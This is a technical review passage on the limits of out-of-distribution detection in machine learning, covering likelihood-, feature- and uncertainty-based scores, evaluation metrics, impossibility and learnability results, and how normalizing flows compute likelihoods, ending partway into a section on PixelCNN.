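# Limits of out-of-distribution detection: why likelihoods, learned features and uncertainty estimates can mislead

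## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than the data used to train a machine-learning model. Suppose a classifier trained to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs is given a photograph of an airplane. It can only output a probability for each animal, and the two must add up to one. It will therefore label the airplane "cat" or "dog", possibly with high confidence, unless its builders have added a way to flag such inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

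Flagging out-of-distribution inputs is useful because a classifier's bad answer looks just like a good one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, describe classifiers that fail without warning, such as a diagnostic model that returns a confident diagnosis for a case it should have passed to a doctor. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the milder example of a food classifier that receives a user's selfie and labels it as a dish. Their more serious example is a self-driving car that meets a scene unlike anything in its training data and should hand control to the driver.

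*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on models that can decline to answer back to 1970 and earlier, and distinguishes two reasons for declining. A model may do badly on an input because the known classes overlap there, or because the input is too unlike anything in the training set. OOD detection aims to find inputs of the second kind, but much of the trouble with it comes from methods that also respond to class overlap.

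### Which differences count

We usually assume that the training data come from an unknown distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. Distribution shift is any difference between this distribution and the one that produces the data a model receives in use. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the training distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another. Strictly, these terms describe where an input came from, which no one can determine from the input alone.

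Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark suite for detectors, found that even the field's founding papers lacked a formal definition, and proposed a demanding one. A second distribution is OOD relative to the first if, for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a region $R$ with

$$P_{\text{OOD}}(R) > \delta \quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{ID}}(R) < \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } \varepsilon > 0.$$

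A second distribution counts as out-of-distribution only if nearly everything it produces falls where the training distribution produces essentially nothing. For example, pictures of cars are out-of-distribution for a dataset of labelled animals. A distribution that overlaps substantially with the training distribution does not qualify, even if the two differ.

Shifts can be covariate or semantic. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the known labels still apply, as when cartoons replace photographs or a hospital buys a different scanner. Formally, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. In a semantic shift, inputs appear whose true class is not among the known labels, as with the airplane. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates the difference with a vision system that faces a semantic shift when it encounters its first bicycle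 and a covariate shift at night, when the objects are familiar but its accuracy will probably drop.

Most research in the field looks only for semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues count a blurred photograph of a dog as ID, even though it clearly comes from a different distribution, because a good classifier should still label it "dog". Whether a detector should flag such an image depends on what the classifier is for, which can't be determined from the pixels. In medical imaging, for example, Yang and colleagues note that operators may want no prediction on an image that differs from the training data in any respect.

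Researchers also call OOD data near if they closely resemble the training data and far if they hardly resemble them at all. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as bird and truck. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count other photographs of objects, from the datasets CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, as near. They count handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenery as far. For ImageNet-1K, whose thousand categories cover much of the visible world, they gave up on sorting by meaning and called a dataset near if existing detectors did badly on it. The border between near and far varies between authors. iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, is far from ImageNet-1K in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark but near to it in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025).

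Anomaly detection is a related and much older field, which Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) trace back to 1969 in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) defines an anomaly as a data point in a region of low probability under the distribution of normal data, and a genuine training example can meet that definition. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) gives an example with horses. A Falabella, a very small breed, is an improbable horse but still a draw from the horse distribution, while a zebra comes from a different distribution. An OOD detector should accept the Falabella and reject the zebra, but a detector that only measures how unusual the animal looks may do the reverse. That survey calls the Falabella an outlier and the zebra an anomaly,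 though other authors use the words interchangeably. In practice, an anomaly detector can treat all normal data as a single class, whereas an OOD detector is usually added to a classifier that must still sort the ID inputs correctly.

### Three families of signal

The source of an input is hidden, so a detector has to compute some other quantity from the input and rely on it differing between ID and OOD inputs. Nearly all the quantities used belong to one of three families.

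**Likelihood under a generative model.** A generative model imitates the distribution of the inputs themselves and needs no labels. For an input $x$ it returns a density $p_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A density is not a probability. It can exceed one, and a probability comes out only after integrating it over a region. The literature says "likelihood" for both, and usually works with the logarithm. Training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the average log-likelihood of the training data as high as possible. As *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (2018) sets out, this is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between the true distribution $p^*$ and the model:

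$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p^*(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p_\theta(x)].$$

Only the second term depends on $\theta$. Both terms are averages over data from $p^*$, so the formula does not directly involve inputs from anywhere else.

For images, researchers often convert log-likelihood to bits per dimension (BPD), which is $-\log_2 p_\theta(x)$ divided by the number of values in the input. A lower BPD means the image is more likely under the model. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. A model in the 2018 paper averaged 3.46 BPD on the test images, which is roughly 10,600 bits per image.

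The idea of using density to detect unfamiliar inputs goes back to Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Where the density of training inputs is low, a network had few examples to learn from, so its output there deserves little trust. Bishop was concerned with industrial uses, where it was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable, and tried the method on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the rule as a one-sided threshold on log-likelihood and report that, with a model of four classes, it detected data from a fifth.

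**Distance in feature space.** Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The last list before the output layer holds the features, $e(x)$, and there are 2,048 of them in ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Training arranges the features so that the output layer can separate the classes, which tends to gather images of one class together. A feature-based detector records where the training images landed and measures how far away a new image lands. The standard choice is the Mahalanobis distance, here in squared form:

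$$S(x) = \min_c \,(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_c).$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features spread around those averages. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to differences in directions where the training features vary a lot. Taking the minimum selects the nearest class.

**Uncertainty of the prediction.** The output layer turns features into logits, one raw score $z_k$ for each class, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

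$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax converts logits of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" into probabilities of 95% and 5%, and logits of 1.2 and 1.0 into 55% and 45%. The hope is that an airplane produces probabilities closer to the second pair. Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced the baseline that started the modern field, which takes the largest softmax probability and treats a low value as a sign of an OOD input. They also used this value to detect wrong answers on ID inputs. It takes almost no extra computation, since the classifier already produces the probabilities. Variants use the entropy of the probabilities or the largest logit. All of these express label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known label applies. Other methods try to measure epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about which model is right given limited data, for instance by training several networks and checking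 how much they disagree.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Whatever signal it uses, a detector gives each input an OOD score $S(x)$, with the sign flipped where necessary so that higher means more OOD, and flags the input if $S(x)$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$. Raising the threshold flags fewer ID inputs by mistake but misses more OOD inputs. Researchers mostly summarise this trade-off with two numbers.

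FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass as ID when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass. Lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", which fits this definition only if "positive" means ID, as it does in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017). Some papers treat OOD as positive instead. *What Information Matters?* (2026) uses the same name for the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the true positive rate is 95%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) notes that both versions are in use, so readers comparing figures across papers need to check which one each paper reports.

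AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three ID inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs score 0.5 and 0.9. The OOD input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

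AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when a classifier is confident on out-of-distribution inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, but the AUROC was 0.90 because real digits usually got even higher confidence. In their other tests, a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 0.95 against photographs of scenes, while a part-of-speech tagger for *Wall Street Journal* text reached only 0.61 against blog posts, which read much more like newspaper prose than tweets do.

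A detector can also have a high AUROC but a poor FPR@95. Liang and colleagues ran the softmax baseline on a different CIFAR-10 network, with cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures as the OOD data. The AUROC was 0.953, but the FPR@95 was 34.7%, meaning that about a third of the OOD images were accepted as in-distribution. Their own method, ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input, cut the FPR@95 to 4.3%. However, they tuned it on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset, and in actual use such samples aren't available in advance. Zhang and colleagues have since criticised tuning on test data for producing overoptimistic results.

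Neither figure depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a system receives 1,000 ID inputs and 10 OOD inputs, and its detector has an FPR@95 of 60%.

| | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ID inputs | 950 | 50 |
| 10 OOD inputs | 6 | 4 |

The operator sees 54 flags, of which only four, about 7%, are correct, and the detector misses the other six OOD inputs. With 1,000 OOD inputs instead of ten, the same detector at the same threshold would raise 400 correct flags and the same 50 false ones. 89% of its flags would then be correct, although its AUROC and FPR@95 would be unchanged. With only ten OOD inputs, even an FPR@95 of zero would leave the operator with 50 false alarms for 10 detections, unless a stricter threshold removed the false alarms without losing detections.

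Hendrycks and Gimpel recognized this problem from the start and reported a third measure to address it, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that are flagged. Precision falls when OOD inputs are rare. *What Information Matters?* cautions that AUROC can look too good on such data. But AUPR is realistic only if the test set contains a realistic share of OOD inputs, and in Hendrycks and Gimpel's test of CIFAR-10 against scenes, two thirds of the images were OOD.

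## What training data alone can and cannot settle

A detector receives one input at a time and has to decide from that input alone whether to flag it. Statisticians would call this a hypothesis test on a sample of one. Write $P$ for the distribution of the training inputs and $Q$ for some other distribution. The null hypothesis is that the input $x$ came from $P$. The alternative is that it came from some $Q$ in a family $\mathcal{Q}$ that does not include $P$:

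$$H_0: x \sim P \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_A: x \sim Q \ \text{ for some } Q \in \mathcal{Q}.$$

In these terms, the OOD score is the test statistic. The test's power is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, its false positive rate is the share of ID inputs that it flags, and AUROC is the area under the curve of power against false positive rate.

Tests of whether data fit a distribution normally use many samples. Ten sixes in a row are strong evidence that a die is loaded, but a single six is not, since a fair die often rolls one. A detector attached to a classifier has to assess each input on its own, because the classifier must answer or decline to answer as each input arrives.

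### Every score has a blind spot

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) asked how well such a test can do when its designer knows $P$ exactly, so that any failure cannot come from too little data or a poor model. They prove (Proposition 1) that for any score computed from $P$, there is a different distribution $Q$ for which the detector flags the same share of inputs from $Q$ as from $P$ at every threshold, so the AUROC is 0.5.

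An input can be drawn from $P$ in two steps. The first step draws a score, with the frequency that scores have under $P$, and the second draws one of the inputs with that score, according to their relative frequencies under $P$. Changing the relative frequencies in the second step gives a new distribution over inputs whose scores follow exactly the same distribution as before, so no threshold on the score can separate the two. This only requires that different inputs share a score, which is hard to avoid when a single number summarizes thousands of pixel values.

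For a likelihood score the troublesome alternatives are easy to build. A fair die gives each face a probability of 1/6. A loaded die that always lands on six produces only throws with probability 1/6 under the fair-die model, just as the fair die does. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath give a continuous example, with $P$ a standard Gaussian in two dimensions. Its log-density,

$$\log p(x_1,x_2) = -\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1^2 + x_2^2),$$

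depends only on the distance from the origin, so moving points around at a fixed distance changes nothing. One of their alternatives takes draws from $P$ and flips the sign of $x_2$ wherever the two coordinates have opposite signs, which empties two quadrants of the plane. The other moves each point to $(z,z)$, where $z^2 = (x_1^2+x_2^2)/2$, so that all the data lie on the diagonal. On a plot, neither looks like the round cloud of $P$, but a detector that uses $\log p$ does no better than chance on either.

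Other scores, such as $|x_1-x_2|$, would detect the points on the diagonal. This difference is zero for all of them and practically never zero for a point from $P$, so it separates the two perfectly. But if $x_1-x_2$ stays as it is under $P$ and $x_1+x_2$ is set to zero, the data all lie on the other diagonal and the score does not change. Every fixed score misses some $Q$, although each $Q$ is detectable by some score.

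How much this matters in practice depends on whether the $Q$ that a given score misses ever occurs, and nobody expects real data to follow a Gaussian squashed onto its diagonal. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath conclude that each score gains power against some alternatives by losing it against others, so it makes little sense to call one score better than another until someone has stated which OOD distributions count.

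Their Proposition 2 concerns errors that remain even when both distributions are known. If $P$ and $Q$ both give positive probability to some region, every test will sometimes be wrong, since an input from that region could have come from either. Suppose the ID data come from $N(0,1)$, the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD data from $N(2,1)$. The best possible detector flags large values of $x$. Its AUROC is 0.921, and at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, it also accepts 36% of OOD inputs. If the means were ten standard deviations apart, the two Gaussians would still overlap, but the best AUROC would be less than one trillionth below 1.

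### The best score needs the other distribution

The rule for that pair of Gaussians comes from a lemma that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933. Among all tests with a given false positive rate, the most powerful one flags the inputs for which the likelihood ratio

$$r(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

is highest, where $p$ and $q$ are the ID and OOD densities. It works like shopping on a budget. Flagging a region of the input space costs the ID probability in that region, in false alarms, and buys the OOD probability there, in detections. To buy as much as possible, take the regions with the best value first. Since the ratio gives the highest power at every false positive rate, it also gives the highest AUROC.

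Most users would rather have the probability that $x$ is OOD, and it puts inputs in the same order. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write it out with Bayes' rule. If a share $\alpha$ of all inputs is OOD, then

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\alpha\, q(x)}{\alpha\, q(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p(x)} = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{r(x)}},$$

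which rises whenever $r(x)$ does. Training data carry information about $p$ and none about $q$ or $\alpha$. The density $p$ settles the matter by itself only where it is zero, because an input that $P$ cannot produce must have come from somewhere else.

Li and colleagues use the same two Gaussians to show what can happen when a detector relies on $p$ alone. They model the ID data as $N(\mu,1)$ and flag inputs with low density under the model. With the true value, $\mu=0$, the detector flags both tails. But the likelihood ratio for this pair is $e^{2x-2}$, which increases with $x$, and OOD inputs hardly ever land in the left tail. Flagging that tail therefore raises false alarms while catching almost no OOD inputs. Moving $\mu$ to the left, away from its true value and from the OOD data, improves detection because the detector then flags fewer inputs on the left and more on the right.

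The AUROC has a simple formula. An OOD draw $y$ gets a higher score than an ID draw $x$ when $(y-\mu)^2 > (x-\mu)^2$, which happens when $y-x$ and $y+x-2\mu$ have the same sign. These are independent Gaussian variables, so with $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of $N(0,1)$,

$$\text{AUROC}(\mu) = \Phi(\sqrt2)\,\Phi\big(\sqrt2(1-\mu)\big) + \big[1-\Phi(\sqrt2)\big]\big[1-\Phi\big(\sqrt2(1-\mu)\big)\big].$$

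| Model mean $\mu$ | AUROC, OOD data from $N(2,1)$ | AUROC, OOD data from $N(-2,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.919 |
| 0 (the truth) | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| towards −∞ | 0.921 | 0.079 |

Li and colleagues point out that the best detector in the middle column is infinitely far from the ID data in Kullback–Leibler divergence. But a model with $\mu=-1$ is useful only if OOD inputs come from the right. When they come from the left, as in the right-hand column, it does no better than chance and the extreme model does far worse, while the true model scores 0.855 in both cases. So a better density model need not make a better detector, but in this example we can't choose an error that improves detection without knowing where $q$ lies.

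The same thing happens with images. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath took Glow, a generative model already trained on CIFAR-10, and treated the images it generates as the ID data, to have a true density to compare against. They then trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of those images and stopped early. The smaller model fit the data clearly worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45 for the original. But it was slightly better at detecting photographs of celebrities' faces as OOD, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

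### Density depends on the coordinates

Detectors that use $p$ alone have another problem, which persists even when $p$ is exact, as Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*.

1. An input is a description of some object, and one object has many descriptions. The same photograph can be a grid of pixel values, a JPEG file or an encrypted file.
2. If a function converts one description into another and can be undone, both carry the same information about the object.
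3. Whether the object is an anomaly depends on the object. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a detector should therefore reach the same verdict from either description.
4. A threshold on density gives different verdicts for different descriptions.

It follows that a density threshold depends on an assumption about the description, one that its users rarely state.

The last premise is a matter of calculus. If $y=f(x)$ for an invertible $f$, the density of $y$ is

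$$p_Y(y) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches space around $x$. Density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

Suppose $X$ is standard normal and $Y=e^X$. Apart from constants, this is how a sound's level in decibels relates to its power. The density of $X$ is 0.40 at $x=0$ and 0.24 at $x=-1$, so $x=0$ looks more typical. The corresponding values of $Y$ are 1 and 0.37. Since the slope of $e^x$ is $e^x$, the densities there are $0.40/1 = 0.40$ and $0.24/0.37 = 0.66$, so $x=-1$ now looks more typical. A detector that flags the least dense 5% of the data flags $x$ below −1.96 or above 1.96 if it works with $X$, but below −3.65 or above 1.65 if it works with $Y$. It therefore treats $x=-3$ as an anomaly only when it works with $X$, and $x=1.8$ only when it works with $Y$.

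Up to a constant, the log-density of $Y$ is $-\tfrac12(x+1)^2$, so it ranks inputs exactly as the model with the wrong mean, $\mu=-1$, does. Switching from decibels to power raises the AUROC of a perfect density model from 0.855 to 0.919 when the OOD data come from $N(2,1)$, but lowers it to 0.5 when they come from $N(-2,1)$.

Le Lan and Dinh take this further by mapping the data to a uniform distribution. In one dimension, the cumulative distribution function does this by replacing each value with the share of the data below it, which gives values spread uniformly between 0 and 1. In more dimensions, the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement does the same one coordinate at a time, conditioning each on the coordinates before it. It requires a density that is positive throughout a convex region. After the map, every point has density 1, whether it started at the centre of the data or far out in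 a tail, so a density threshold cannot distinguish between them.

A suitable choice of coordinates can make density rank inputs in any order. For any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number, stretching a single coordinate by the factor $p(x)/s(x)$ makes the new density equal to $s(x)$ everywhere. Fixing the final distribution in advance doesn't solve the problem, because in two or more dimensions, for any normal point and any anomaly, there is a map that swaps their densities while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Training an encoder to produce perfectly Gaussian features therefore doesn't guarantee which inputs end up near the centre.

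Pixel values depend on many choices, including how sensors are tuned and how images are shrunk. In high dimensions, the small effects of these choices on density add up. Suppose one image format spaces dark tones twice as widely as another but spaces bright tones the same. The density of a dark CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, then falls by a factor of $2^{3072}$, or exactly one bit per dimension, while the density of a bright image stays the same.

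Le Lan and Dinh built an example image using ordinary colour values. Most of its 15,625 pixels are close to black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A viewer would easily pick out the white pixels. But the near-black pixels spread over a volume of colour space a thousand times larger than the white pixels do, so the two groups have the same density. A density threshold therefore flags only the grey pixels.

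The argument doesn't carry over directly to models that assign probabilities to discrete inputs, because relabelling the outcomes leaves their probabilities unchanged. For these models, the arbitrary choice is how finely to divide the outcomes. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that tracks the frequency of each breed will typically rate any dog as 100 times more OOD-like than any cat, while a model that only distinguishes dogs from cats will not. The coarser model is better for a detector meant to catch other species, but the breed frequencies don't indicate that.

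One can argue that a detector's verdicts needn't be invariant to the choice of coordinates. Choosing pixels over encrypted bytes is a judgement about which differences between images matter, and a verdict isn't defective just because it reflects that judgement. Anyone who argues this concedes most of what Le Lan and Dinh want, which is for designers to state such prior knowledge openly. They recommend scores that divide $p$ by the density of an explicit background distribution. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. The background is still a guess at $q$, but anyone can inspect it.

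### How much the replies rescue

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reply that no change of coordinates can move a point into the support of the data, because a density of zero stays zero. If OOD inputs lie outside the support, a perfect density model ranks all of them below all ID inputs in every coordinate system, and the AUROC is 1. They admit that the assumption about the support is untestable, but find it reasonable for the standard image benchmarks, since nobody would expect even a very large sample from the distribution behind CIFAR-10 to include a house number.

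Le Lan and Dinh assume a density that is positive everywhere, on the grounds that even slight Gaussian noise on either dataset makes the supports overlap. This is a weak argument about what is possible in principle, since such an overlap may barely affect a detector that uses the likelihood ratio. It is stronger against the detectors people actually build. Deep density models spread some probability over the whole input space, so their users see only positive numbers, whose ranking depends on the coordinates. Disjoint supports therefore help a detector that knows the support, but do little for one that has only a fitted density and a threshold. Whether the fit or the threshold is then at fault is a question about typical sets and estimation error.

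Another defence of density-based detection uses the likelihood ratio. If OOD data are uniform, so that $q(x)=c$ wherever $p$ is positive, then $r(x)=c/p(x)$, and flagging low density is the same as flagging a high ratio. Bishop already argued in 1994 that a density threshold is the right decision rule in this case. Järve and colleagues extend the argument by showing that, under the same assumption, no score can achieve a higher AUROC than the density. They take this as evidence that density-based detection is sound in principle.

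The argument holds whenever points with equal $p$ also have equal $q$ and the ratio $q/p$ rises as $p$ falls, so $q$ need not be uniform. If the ID data come from $N(0,1)$, OOD data from a wider Gaussian with the same centre meet this condition. OOD data from $N(2,1)$ do not, because $x=2$ and $x=-2$ have the same density under $N(0,1)$ but the OOD density is about 3,000 times higher at $x=2$.

But changing coordinates can make a uniform distribution non-uniform, so the result holds only in the coordinates where the distribution is assumed to be uniform. In pixel space, a uniform draw gives every pixel an independent random colour and looks like television static. A threshold on density in pixel space is therefore the ideal detector of static, but this does not predict how well it will detect images of house numbers.

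Järve and colleagues suggest that it may always be possible to transform the space so that the OOD data become uniform, but they leave the proof to future work. Le Lan and Dinh's construction provides a proof for a broad class of cases. Applying the Knothe–Rosenblatt map for $Q$ instead of $P$ makes the OOD data uniform and turns the ID density into $p(x)/q(x)$, the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio $q(x)/p(x)$. Building these coordinates requires complete knowledge of $q$, so choosing coordinates for a density threshold amounts to choosing an OOD distribution.

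### When detection is learnable

So far we have assumed that the detector's designer knows $P$ exactly. In practice, the designer has only a finite sample and hopes that the OOD data will be manageable. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines which kinds of OOD data are manageable, using PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory, which studies what an algorithm can guarantee from limited data.

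They call a pair of ID and OOD distributions, mixed in some proportion, a domain. Fix a set of domains that the algorithm should be able to handle and a set $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers that it may output. The risk $R_D(h)$ is the expected loss of classifier $h$ on domain $D$, counting wrong labels, false alarms and missed OOD inputs. Detection is learnable if there is a single algorithm $A$ that receives $n$ ID examples $S$ and satisfies

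$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n)\to 0,$$

for every domain in the set. Ordinary supervised learning can meet this kind of demand for all distributions at once. Fang and colleagues proved that OOD detection cannot, for any $\mathcal{H}$ that offers more than one way of dividing inputs into ID and OOD.

Overlap between ID and OOD inputs is one obstacle. The algorithm never learns the share $\alpha$ of OOD inputs, so whatever classifier it outputs has risk $(1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}} + \alpha R^{\text{out}}$, which is a straight line in $\alpha$. The best achievable risk bends as $\alpha$ grows, because the best classifier accepts the region of overlap when nearly all inputs are ID and flags it when nearly all are OOD. No single classifier can therefore achieve the best risk at every $\alpha$.

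Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, obtained similar impossibility results for AUROC, which does not depend on $\alpha$, so the unknown $\alpha$ does not fully explain the problem. Suppose the OOD data all sit at one point that ID data can also produce. The best ranking puts that point last, on its own. If the OOD data sit at another such point, that one has to come last instead, so no single ranking is best in both cases.

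Disjoint supports remove these conflicts but do not guarantee that detection is learnable. For fully connected neural networks, with or without the usual softmax-based scores, the 2022 paper proves that some network size makes detection learnable across all domains with disjoint supports if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images form a finite set, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images of CIFAR-10's size. An algorithm that must handle any OOD distribution with disjoint support can safely accept only the images it has already seen.

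Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result and then looked for ways around it. They proved that if disjoint supports are the only assumption, no rule can keep its expected risk below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ on every domain, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of inputs that are OOD. If 10% of inputs are OOD, this bound is 0.09, compared with a risk of 0.10 for a system that flags nothing. They also disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper that detection is learnable whenever some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ is perfect and $\mathcal{H}$ is simple enough for supervised learning. Their counterexample is a very simple class of rules, each of which accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one, and no amount of ID data reveals which number to exclude.

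Fang and colleagues' definition requires a sample size that works for every domain in the set. Garov and Chaudhuri relax it by also considering algorithms that are sure to stop eventually but may need more data for some ID distributions than for others.

| What the designer knows | Learnable if the sample size may depend on the ID distribution? | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
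| The supports are disjoint | No | No |
| A gap of more than $\tau$ separates the supports | Yes | Yes, if the ID support also has bounded diameter |
| Disjoint supports, and a limit on how sharply the ID (or the OOD) density can change | Yes | Yes, if the ID support also has bounded diameter |
| Disjoint supports, and the ID support is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
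| The same, and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The positive answers come from simple algorithms. If the gap $\tau$ between ID and OOD data is known, the detector accepts everything within a distance $\tau$ of some training example. It never accepts an OOD input, and it covers more of the ID data as examples accumulate. If the ID data have a convex support, the detector accepts every point in the convex hull of the training examples. This fails if nearly all the ID data lie on the edge of a disc, because a polygon with its corners on a circle touches the circle only at those corners. Requiring the ID distribution to have a density rules out such cases.

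The limit on how sharply a density can change is the most interesting condition, because it allows the supports of the in-distribution and OOD data to be arbitrarily close. This covers near-OOD detection, which Fang and colleagues had left as an open question. A density that must fall to zero gradually puts little probability near the border, so mistakes there add little to the expected error.

They had also found cases where detection is learnable. If the input space is bounded and only finitely many ID distributions are possible, detection is learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single classifier can come arbitrarily close to the best possible result on both the ID data and every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Detection is also learnable if the input space is closed and bounded and there is a gap between the ID and OOD supports. In that case, flagging inputs by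 their distance to the nearest training examples works.

All these conditions require knowledge that the training data don't contain. The gap $\tau$ is a distance to inputs that nobody has collected, so it can't be learned from ID samples, and it changes with the choice of coordinates. The guarantees can also require an enormous number of samples. In 3,072 dimensions, it takes at least $2^{3072}$ balls of radius $\tau$ to cover a ball of radius $2\tau$. Real photographs occupy only a small part of pixel space, so the worst case may be far from typical. Garov and Chaudhuri similarly suspect that practical detectors may succeed because real data and the standard benchmarks happen to have favorable properties of this kind, but they leave identifying those properties to future work.

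## Why generative models can rate unfamiliar images as more likely

Bishop's rule of flagging low-density images works only if a model trained on one kind of image gives a low density to other kinds. Researchers at DeepMind tested this in 2018 and found that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs themselves.

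### How the models compute a likelihood

The best-studied models in this work are normalizing flows, which give the exact density of any input. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, describe a flow as an invertible function that converts between data and draws from a simple base distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. Call the function $f$ and let $z=f(x)$ be the list of numbers it computes from an image $x$. To generate an image, the flow draws a $z$ and runs $f$ backwards. To score an image, it runs $f$ forwards and applies the change-of-variables rule behind Le Lan and Dinh's argument, solved for the density of $x$:

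$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term is high when $z$ lies near the centre of the Gaussian. The second, the volume term, is high when $f$ stretches the space around $x$.

For a CIFAR-10 image the determinant belongs to a matrix with 3,072 rows and columns, which is too slow to compute directly for every image. Flows therefore use steps whose determinants are easy. A coupling layer splits its input into halves $x_a$ and $x_b$, copies $x_b$, and rescales and shifts $x_a$:

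$$y_a = e^{s(x_b)}\odot x_a + t(x_b), \qquad y_b = x_b,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Neural networks compute $s$ and $t$, and they can be as complicated as the designer likes, because nobody has to invert them. Since $y_b$ equals $x_b$, anyone can recompute $s$ and $t$ from the output and undo the step. Its log-determinant is just the sum of the entries of $s$.

For example, suppose an "image" has two values, 0.3 and 0.8, and the networks turn 0.8 into $s=0.5$ and $t=-1$. The layer outputs $e^{0.5}\times 0.3-1=-0.51$ and 0.8. The Gaussian log-density of this output is −2.29 and the volume term adds 0.5, so the log-density of the input is −1.79. A real flow stacks many such layers, mixes the values between layers so that every value gets changed, and adds up the log-determinants. Glow, the flow in most of these experiments, mixes them with small learned matrices that combine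 the colour channels of each pixel. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, flows went out of fashion around 2021 and returned in 2025 with Apple's TarFlow.

PixelCNN, a second kind of model, also gives exact likelihoods. It goes through an image one value at a time, predicts each value from those before it, and multiplies the predicted probabilities:

$$p(x) = p(x_1)\prod_{i=2}^{D} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

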